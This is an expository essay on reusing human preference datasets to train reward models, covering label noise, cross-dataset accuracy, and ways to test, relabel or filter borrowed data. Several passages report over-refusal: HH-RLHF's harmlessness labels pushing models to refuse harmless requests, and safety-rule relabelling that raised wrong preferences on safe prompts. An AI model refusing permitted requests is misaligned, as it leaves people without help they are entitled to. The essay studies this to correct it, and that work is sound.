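The lenient annotator may be making careful distinctions, perhaps between a request for a recipe and a novelist's question about addiction. Both annotators might repeat their own ratings exactly a year later. But the filter would remove the lenient one, even though it is coherent to think that many questions about drugs are harmless. This could also explain why less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65).

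Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds can discard valid data and that some odd ratings may reflect values they don't understand. They also report that demographics, politics and religion predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't remove an identifiable social group. But it could still remove people who share an unusual view of harm, since they may not have a religion or an age in common. It would be safer to have annotators judge some items twice and remove only the annotators who often contradict themselves. It is still unknown whether any such filter leads to a better reward model.

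### Does the question format change the answer?

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether it matters if a label comes from a direct choice between two responses or from separate scores for each. They had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge the same 720 pairs from HH-RLHF in both ways. In one task, participants scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they picked the better response or said they had no preference. The instructions asked only about "quality", which the researchers deliberately left open to interpretation.

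| | Same answer | Opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| One person, scoring and choosing | 60% | 12% |
| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 19% |
| Two people, both scoring | 54% | 14% |

In the remaining cases, one of the two answers was "no preference" or a tied score. Random answers with the same overall proportions as the direct choices would match about 36% of the time and be opposites about 32% of the time.

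Changing the format therefore made an exact match about as unlikely as changing the person did, but led to fewer outright reversals. The format also affected which pairs people found difficult. Only about a quarter of the pairs that sharply divided annotators in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things.

Part of the mismatch is surely because people don't always make the same choice twice, even in the same format. The experiment didn't repeat any choices in the same format, so it can't show how much of the mismatch came from the change in format. Still, anyone who pools HH-RLHF's direct choices with pairs made from UltraFeedback's scores shouldn't assume that both sets of labels measure the same thing.

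### Predicting another dataset's labels

Labels could be imperfect in all these ways and still be useful, if a reward model trained on one dataset could predict the preferences in another. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this while developing a way to score unfinished responses. These are the results for ordinary reward models, trained on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or an 80,000-pair mixture from Skywork:

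| Tested on | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on Skywork | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 61.9% | 58.1% |
| Skywork | 74.0% | 92.6% | 82.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.1% | 71.7% | 81.1% |

The Skywork model seems to collapse, from 92.6% on its own data to 61.9% on HH-RLHF. But part of this fall comes from errors in the test labels. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, then

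measured accuracy − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (true accuracy − 50%)

If a quarter of a test's labels were wrong, a perfect reward model would score 75%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 65%. HH-RLHF's labels are probably quite noisy, since even the model trained on them scored only 72.2%. Comparing models on the same test is therefore fairer. On HH-RLHF, the Skywork model scored about 10 points lower than the model trained on HH-RLHF, and the UltraFeedback model scored 14 points lower.

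The formula also implies that random errors in the test labels shrink every model's lead over guessing by the same factor, so they don't change the ratio between two models' leads. On HH-RLHF, the Skywork model's lead was 54% of the home model's, and the UltraFeedback model's was 36%. Random errors can't explain those gaps, so something systematic must differ, such as the kinds of prompt, the quality of the responses or what annotators rewarded.

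The HH-RLHF model did about as well on the other two datasets as on its own, so its low accuracy on its own test set reflects the test labels more than what the model learned. Its training labels evidently contain preferences that other annotators share. The UltraFeedback model was slightly more accurate on Skywork than on its own test set. Every model scored well above chance on the other datasets, but the most accurate model on each dataset was always the one trained on that dataset's labels.

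### "Helpful" and "harmless" across datasets

Some of these losses could come from mixing different aims, because HH-RLHF covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, compared datasets that share an aim. They mainly wanted to know whether a large model can learn from labels that a smaller model produced, but they also trained reward models on the original labels as a reference. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on three helpfulness datasets:

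| Tested on | Trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 72.6% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 67.8% | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.5% | 73.5% | 77.3% |

Borrowed labels lowered scores by 4 to 12 points among these three datasets, although all of them are supposed to reward helpfulness. Le and colleagues report an average loss of 5.2 points across helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and two model families. Most of that comes from the helpfulness datasets, where the average loss was 8.4 points, which implies a loss of only about 2 points for the three harmlessness datasets.

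That difference is consistent with "helpful" having more meanings than "harmless", but the helpfulness datasets also differ more in other ways. Prompts in HelpSteer3 average 565 tokens, compared with 162 in Anthropic's data, and chosen responses average 389 tokens, compared with 56. The harmlessness datasets all have fairly short examples. Le and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the effects of prompts, response styles and annotation rules.

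One proposed training method keeps a reward model's internal representations close to those of the original language model. It nearly eliminated the extra loss from using a small model's labels, leaving 0.2 points on average. But most of the loss from changing datasets remained, and that loss occurred even with the original labels. A better training method may not help much if the borrowed labels reward different qualities from those wanted in the new setting.

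### Which comparisons the data contain

A reward model can also fail on new responses when all its labels are right. Suppose annotators compare response A with B, and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. These two sets of scores would then fit their labels equally well:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of scores | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second set of scores | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

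Both put A one point above B and C one point above D, but they disagree about whether A is better than C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this weakness with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two scoring rules f and g that a reward model could learn, they calculate

(average squared difference between the gaps that f and g predict on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over the responses the developer cares about)

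Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. In the example it is zero, because the two rules predict identical gaps on the training pairs but different scores overall. The lower the connectivity, the larger the errors a reward model can make on the target responses while still fitting its training data.

They tested the idea by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, with new labels from one of the Skywork reward models. The margin is the size of the gaps between the scores each model learned:

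| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets with a strong focus on safety, even though its labels are only Reddit votes. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's broader coverage of the comparisons in the test, and UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to UltraFeedback's larger margin. These explanations are plausible, but four datasets are too few to establish them, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. In their experiments with artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high.

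Connectivity depends only on which responses annotators compared, so a reuser can calculate it without looking at the labels. For the same reason, a reuser can't use it to detect differences in what annotators meant by "helpful". Reversing every label in a dataset, for example, wouldn't change its connectivity.

### The preferences people share

The best argument for reuse is that most people want much the same from a chatbot. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for these common preferences in 18,319 votes from LMArena. They showed GPT-4o each question, both responses and the voter's choice, and asked for the likely reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 differently worded preferences, which it then grouped into 230 categories. The 21 categories the researchers kept, each appearing in at least 1% of the data, covered over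 89% of the original preferences.

The most common reason GPT-4o gave for a vote was clarity, which appeared in 48% of votes, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). To check these explanations, the researchers asked 50 people to choose from several possible reasons why a voter had preferred a response. They chose GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time and "other reasons" 8% of the time. The categories also helped explain votes within individual topics.

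This is good evidence that a short list of qualities can describe what people like across many subjects. If so, labels that reward a clear and accurate explanation of photosynthesis should also help a model explain tax law. But all the votes came from one website, so the study didn't test whether the same list works for other datasets.

A shared list also doesn't mean people agree on how to rank responses. Thoroughness and conciseness are both on it, and two people who value both may still disagree about whether an answer is too long. Priorities also varied by topic, with voters caring about humour in questions about the arts but hardly at all in questions about computer science. The clarity category alone combines 474 of the original preferences, so it may hide much disagreement about what makes an answer clear.

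The method was also likely to find agreement because the prompt asked GPT-4o to give "stylistic" reasons. That focus on style could hide the strong dislike of refusals that Movva and colleagues found on the same site. The common preferences therefore support reusing labels about style and clarity more than labels about what a model should refuse.

### The portability trap

The "portability trap" that Chehbouni and colleagues saw in the reuse of HH-RLHF takes its name from a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst and colleagues. They pointed out that computer scientists are trained to write code that works in many settings, which they do by leaving out the details of each one. This is good practice for a sorting algorithm, but whether a decision is fair depends on the social setting, so a system that is fair in one place may do harm in another even if its code stays the same.

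The "chosen" and "rejected" columns leave out who was asking and why, so any training program can read them. A crowdworker testing a general chatbot might reasonably prefer a response that declines to discuss medication doses and recommends seeing a doctor over one that guesses confidently. In a tool for hospital pharmacists, the same response would be useless because the person asking is already an expert on medication.

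Some preference labels remain valid outside the setting that produced them. For example, a crowdworker's preference for a correct dose over an incorrect one is just as valid in a hospital. But labels in the same format are not always equally valid in a new setting.

### Evidence or authority?

A label can be worth training on because it is probably right or because the person who gave it was entitled to decide. These two reasons lead to different conclusions about reuse.

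When an annotator marks one program as better because it runs, the label is evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on the annotator. Any competent person could have provided the label, and a developer who runs the program and sees it crash can overrule it. This kind of label is equally good evidence when the dataset is reused in another country.

The answers to other questions depend on the people concerned. Suppose the members of a trade union vote on whether its chatbot should discuss party politics. The result counts because it is their chatbot. A second union can't adopt the result as its own members' decision, however carefully the first union ran the vote. It can use the vote as evidence of what its members might want, but it would have to find out whether they agree.

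This affects the strength of Ghafouri and colleagues' argument. If people form their preferences on the spot, their labels are poor evidence of any lasting view. But a vote still counts if the voter decides in the polling booth. Similarly, preferences formed on the spot are less of a problem when labels serve as decisions, provided that people knew they were deciding something and had a fair chance to think about it.

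Few annotators have agreed to set the rules for another company's product. Anthropic's crowdworkers were paid to work on a research project, and visitors to LMArena were comparing chatbots. PRISM comes closer, because its participants described their own values and rated answers to their own questions, but they did not agree to set those rules either. A reuser who says that a chatbot reflects the values of people in 75 countries is claiming an authority that the participants did not give it.

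Somebody has to decide how a model behaves, and 1,500 people from many countries may well be a better guide than a few engineers. That is a good reason to consult their labels, but the engineers still choose which dataset to use, which labels to keep and how to settle conflicts, so they remain responsible for the result. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point when they describe alignment as partly a political question about whose judgements count as human values.

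### When reuse is sound

For labels to measure preferences even in their original setting, Ghafouri and colleagues say that annotators must understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and answer through an interface that doesn't distort them. Moving the labels to a new setting adds further conditions:

- **The question still fits.** What annotators meant by "better" has to be what the reuser wants a high score to mean.
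- **The new users would judge similarly.** This matters little for facts and a great deal for tone, religion, politics and refusals.
- **The comparisons are relevant.** The pairs must differ in the ways that matter for the responses the new model will produce.
- **The reuser takes responsibility for choices about values.** The labels can inform these choices, but the original annotators can't make them on behalf of people they were never asked about.

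A company that trains a coding assistant on pairs in which one program works and the other fails would probably meet all four conditions, even if the labels came from strangers on another continent. A mental health charity that used HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels to teach its chatbot how to respond to people in distress would struggle to meet any of them. Most of the red-teamers weren't in distress, and nobody asked them how a charity should treat people who seek its help.

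## How can a developer test and repair a borrowed dataset?

The easiest way to test a borrowed dataset is to spend an afternoon reading it, which is how Argilla's staff found the scoring error in UltraFeedback. Other methods take more time or money, from an AI-written summary of the labels to a new round of annotation. A developer can stop testing once the labels look either good enough for the job or clearly unsuitable.

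### Summarising what annotators rewarded

160,000 pairs are too many to read, so researchers have built tools to summarise them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses an AI model to guess the rules behind the labels. The model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the program keeps the rules that best reproduce the original labels.

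They also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 pairs. One rule was to choose the response that put neutrality above information. Among the pairs where this rule applied, it matched 58.0% of PRISM's labels but only 40.8% of LMArena's. Choosing the response with a numbered list matched 72% of PRISM's labels and 62% of LMArena's. A developer who pools the two datasets would therefore get conflicting labels about neutrality and a shared bias towards numbered lists.

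These rules only correlate with the labels, as do the features that Movva and colleagues found. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of rules could fit the same labels equally well.

Some tools describe a dataset's text more than its preferences. For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers classified 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by the main human value in each. Information seeking accounted for 37% and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, while justice and rights made up only 3%. Someone building a legal advice chatbot could learn from this that the dataset has little about rights. However, the researchers used both chosen and rejected responses, so the percentages don't show which values people preferred and would be the same if every label were reversed.

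*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined what a reward model had learned by comparing two small ones from OpenAssistant, an earlier model trained without HH-RLHF and a later one trained partly on it. Other things being equal, the earlier model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, while the later one scored it 2.09 points higher. The later model had therefore learned the dataset's main lesson, to favor harmless text, but it still gave the rejected response a higher score in 26% of HH-RLHF's pairs.

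One likely reason is that the two responses in many pairs barely differ. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and in 73% of pairs both responses received the same marks. A finer scale would separate more of the pairs, but Revel and colleagues also read some themselves and often couldn't tell the two responses apart, and relabelling can't make such pairs informative.

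### Relabelling a random sample

A developer can test whether the old labels suit a new product by having its own annotators judge a random sample of the pairs under its own instructions, without seeing the old labels. Because both groups judge the same text, any consistent disagreement must come from the people, the instructions or some other part of the collection context.

Suppose they judge 400 pairs and agree with the old labels on 70% of them. The 95% margin of error is

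1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 pairs. By the same formula, Anthropic's small check, in which researchers agreed with crowdworkers on 63% of about 320 pairs, has a margin of about 5 points.

Whether 70% agreement with the old labels is good depends on how often the developer's annotators agree with one another. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give about 65% as a commonly observed rate between human annotators, and OpenAI's screened annotators reached 73%. If two of the developer's own annotators agree only 70% of the time, the old labels match an annotator's judgments as often as a colleague's labels do. If they agree 90% of the time, something is wrong with the old labels, at least for this developer's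 purposes.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that every pair has a right answer under the developer's instructions. Each annotator finds it with probability a, and each old label matches it with probability b. If all errors are independent, then

agreement between two annotators = a² + (1 − a)²

agreement with the old labels = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

When agreement with the old labels is 70%, the results are as follows:

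| Agreement between the developer's annotators | Accuracy of each annotator | Accuracy of the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 72% |

Some pairs are hard for everybody, so real errors aren't independent and these figures are rough. The developer can measure both kinds of agreement at once by having two people judge every pair. At five minutes per judgement, 800 judgements would take about 67 hours.

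A random sample may contain too few of the pairs that matter most. If a tenth of the dataset concerns refusals, only about 40 of the 400 sampled pairs will, and the margin of error for that group is 14 points. Drawing a fixed number of pairs from each important group is better. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses such a sample to check AI judges' labels. Two people independently choose the better response, and the paper reports Cohen's kappa for each type of scenario.

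The developer should also read the disputed pairs (120 in this example). If the disagreements go in both directions on every subject, they are probably noise, which reward models tolerate well. But if the developer's annotators choose the more cautious response in 30 out of 35 disputed pairs about medication, the two groups are evidently following different rules, and a reward model trained on the old labels will learn the wrong one.

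### Filtering and relabelling the whole dataset

Two people can judge 400 pairs in a week, but larger repairs usually depend on AI judges. In the largest repair so far, Liu and colleagues reduced 40 million public pairs to 26 million.

Their annotators first checked a small set of pairs. The team trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong and searched the public data for similar ones. AI judges labelled these similar pairs, guided by human-labelled examples. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. The reward models and AI judges sorted the rest without further human help.

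Human input seems to have mattered most. In a test of the first round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the AI judges alone.

The researchers also varied what the human annotators had to work with:

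| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a full set of instructions, search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Each version used a different sample of pairs, and the choice of sample alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be due to chance. People who saw only the text, which is all that many public datasets preserve, therefore did little to improve the reward model. Paying for human labels isn't enough if annotators lack the instructions and tools to judge well.

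The project also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs it had discarded. Adding these pairs back raised the best reward model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. This repair was automatic and covered many subjects, whereas Movva and colleagues had reversed up to a thousand LMArena votes for one specific reason. The higher score doesn't show that every reversal was right, and some of the original labels may have recorded a reasonable minority view.

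A cheaper approach is to filter with an existing reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* built the UltraMix dataset by scoring both responses in every pair with a reward model called FsfairX. In four of the five source datasets, the chosen response scored higher only 70–80% of the time. UltraMix excludes pairs in which the chosen response did not score higher, as well as pairs with badly written prompts or low-scoring chosen responses.

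The first attempt at filtering removed too much. The share of prompts asking for information fell from 49% in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, to 29%, and the trained models got slightly worse at following instructions. Adding 20,000 carefully chosen pairs fixed this. A Llama model trained on the final mixture averaged 56.0 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO. A filter can unintentionally change the mix of subjects in a dataset, so a developer should compare the prompts before and after filtering.

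Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, used written rules to relabel part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of responses, a small model selected five rules that were relevant and likely to give the two responses different scores. Llama 3 70B scored both responses on those rules, and the response with the higher average score was labelled as chosen.

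They then trained reward models on 5,000 pairs with either the original human labels or the new ones. These are the results on the safety part of RewardBench:

| Type of test | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a model should refuse | 72.8 | 90.1 |
| Dangerous requests | 93.0 | 98.0 |
| Offensive requests | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Safe XSTest prompts that contain alarming words | 94.0 | 89.6 |
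| Overall | 91.2 | 93.7 |

The new labels improved the overall score, but the reward model did worse on safe prompts, preferring the wrong response 10.4% of the time, up from 6.0%. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss this. HH-RLHF already had a reputation for making models refuse harmless requests, and the new labels made that problem worse.

### The AI judge's own context

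Relabeling a dataset with an AI judge replaces the original collection context with the judge's own. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4's definition of safety and Llama's interpretation of it determined the labels, replacing the judgments of a California company's crowdworkers. All 100 rules concerned safety, so a response gained little by answering a harmless question well, which probably explains the extra refusals.

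Filtering has the same problem. FsfairX was trained on Preference 700K, so using it as a filter favours pairs that agree with that mixture. The UltraMix results were similar with a second reward model, but this is reassuring only if that model was trained on different data, and open reward models often share training data.

Agreement between AI models can therefore look like independent confirmation when it isn't. Revel and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where both OpenAssistant models did, but in only 34% of those where both disagreed with it, excluding pairs where GPT-4 Turbo had no preference. The human labels in the second group may well be mistakes, but the AI models may also share a view of helpfulness and harmlessness that the crowdworkers didn't hold. A developer can settle the question by having its own annotators relabel a sample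 according to its rules.

Written instructions help an AI judge set aside its usual preferences, but not completely. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a dataset, had GPT-4o extract rules from 65 of the pairs, and tested whether AI judges could apply these rules to new pairs. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels with the rules and 27% without them. Given the same rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing. Newer models probably follow unusual instructions better, but a developer whose content rules differ from the judge's training should check that the judge follows them, using pairs that people have labelled.

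### Keeping only the prompts

If both responses in most pairs are poor, the prompts may be the only part worth keeping. Li and colleagues took 12,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and used them to train two small Llama models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote new responses, and the researchers' rule-based reward model scored them. On SafetyBench, a test of several kinds of safety, the smaller model's average rose from 54.2 to 56.8 and the larger model's from 76.7 to 77.4. Meta had already given both models safety training, so there may have been little left to gain.

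Keeping the prompts but generating new responses with the developer's own model removes the poor responses from 2022 and their labels. It also produces on-policy data, which tends to suit well-tuned models. However, the prompts still reflect what Anthropic's crowdworkers thought to ask when trying to provoke a chatbot, and the quality of the result depends on the new reward model or annotators used to judge the responses.

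### Telling the reward model which criterion applies

A developer can also restore some of the missing context. Pitis and colleagues built a test in which the better response depends on a stated criterion. In one example, someone asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. Each is better under a different criterion, so a reward model can't reliably identify the better response unless it is given the criterion.

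An ordinary reward model chose correctly 51% of the time without the criterion and 87% with it. After further training on similar examples, it reached 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples to be clear-cut, so these figures are a best case.

The researchers also showed where errors can arise when a reward model predicts how much better one response is than another:

total error ≤ error when the model has the right context + change in its prediction caused by having the wrong context

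A developer building a tool for hospital pharmacists knows that its users are experts and can say so in the context, which should remove most of the second error. The first error remains and may be large. For instance, when the researchers told reward models to rate bad responses higher, most of the models' choices on LMArena pairs should have reversed, but the specially trained model still picked the voters' favourite 52% of the time.

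Guessing the context afterwards is less useful. When GPT-4 used the prompt and responses to guess what each LMArena voter might have wanted, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. A few known preferences from the same person can help more. In a test with five invented users, a profile written from 32 examples of a user's choices raised average accuracy from 53% to 76%, compared with 80% for the user's actual profile.

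Pitis and colleagues suggest spending some of the annotation budget on describing the context instead of ranking more responses. A developer reusing several datasets could also add each one's original instructions to its prompts during training, then replace them with their own afterwards. Pitis and colleagues didn't test this, and a reward model trained on only three or four sets of instructions might not generalize to a new set.

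Other projects train reward models on many criteria. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives its reward model a written principle along with each prompt and tests the model on principles that weren't in its training data. *RLBFF* (2025) uses 1,414 distinct principles, such as "clarity of guidance". Part of its test set comes from judgements by HelpSteer3's annotators, including whether a response contained errors or left out key information. NVIDIA never released these judgements, so developers who reuse the public version of HelpSteer3 don't have them.

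### Editing what a model has inferred

A choice between two responses rarely reveals which of their differences mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We would assume the student chose Brown for its small classes rather than its place in the alphabet, but nothing in a standard preference model rules out the alphabetical explanation.

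One method has an AI model list reasons for choosing each of many options, then condense those reasons into 10 or 15 named qualities, such as privacy or emotional depth. The preference model then learns how much a person values each quality. After every choice, the person can see what the model has inferred and correct it.

They tested this on about 900 people, who each made 20 choices, either between responses to moral dilemmas or between films. Using named qualities improved predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films over a weak baseline, the same number of random combinations of features. A standard statistical method for finding the main differences between options did about as well as named qualities for films and slightly worse for dilemmas.

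Letting people correct the model improved predictions for dilemmas by a further 2.3 to 4.5 points, depending on how they made the corrections. For films, one form of correction improved predictions by 2.6 points and the other didn't help. Participants preferred the corrected descriptions of their tastes even when the corrections hadn't improved predictions, so a developer can't take users' approval as proof that the corrections worked.

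The original annotators of a borrowed dataset aren't available to correct inferences about their preferences. A developer could edit the inferences instead, for example by removing a preference for numbered lists, but the result would then reflect the developer's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the first part of their method to chatbot responses, where the named qualities captured only 6% of the variation, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. They haven't yet tested with people whether editing improves predictions about chatbot responses.

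### Writing new rules for contested topics

Some developers prefer not to use borrowed labels for controversial topics. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss language model, argues that ready-made preference data and reward models generally ignore the values of particular populations. The model's developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter for these topics, with 11 articles on subjects such as preventing harm and resolving conflicts between values.

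They then asked Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. On average, 97.3% of those who gave an opinion agreed, or 91% if "neutral" and "unsure" answers count as not agreeing. Support was lowest for the article on respecting the limits of professional competence, at 92.6%. Respondents ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning as the most important, which implies that most of them want a chatbot to be logical and use verified facts.

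The developers gave the charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from another company, and had it score Apertus's responses from 1 to 9. They used the scores and direct comparisons of the best five responses to guide the final training. To test the scoring, they had the same model make good responses progressively worse and checked that the scores fell.

This is much better evidence of local support than labels from strangers, but it covers only the principles, not their application. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should prevent harm, yet people may disagree about what that means for a question on assisted dying. Qwen applies the principles, and the test on deliberately degraded text doesn't show whether Swiss residents would agree with its decisions. A few hundred judgements from residents on real pairs would help show whether they do.

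*Thomson* (2026) takes a similar approach to building models for "sovereign AI". Its developers started with an existing constitution and automatically generated a description of the expected behaviour on each contested issue. They checked some of these descriptions by hand. A testing program then produced questions designed to push the model away from the expected behaviour. The developers also penalised the model for refusing to discuss issues that people might have good reason to ask about. HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels often encouraged such refusals.

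### When to collect new data

New labels are often unnecessary when the errors in the old ones are random. In that case, the information in n labels is roughly proportional to n × (2b − 1)², where b is their accuracy. A label that is 72% accurate therefore carries about a quarter as much information as one that is 95% accurate. If the old labels are 72% accurate and new ones would be 95% accurate, a developer would need about 12,500 new labels to match 50,000 old ones, so using the old ones may be cheaper.

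This calculation doesn't help if the old labels consistently favor the wrong thing. New data is the better choice when the developer's annotators agree with one another but keep disagreeing with the old labels in the same direction. An AI judge can correct some of these errors if it reliably applies the developer's rules, but checking that requires human labels.

New data is also better when the old pairs don't contain the comparison that matters, or when the original annotators lacked the users' language or expertise.

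A developer can replace only part of a borrowed dataset. A bank, for example, could keep the public labels about clear writing and correct arithmetic, but replace the pairs about debt, fraud and complaints with a few thousand that its own annotators have judged.
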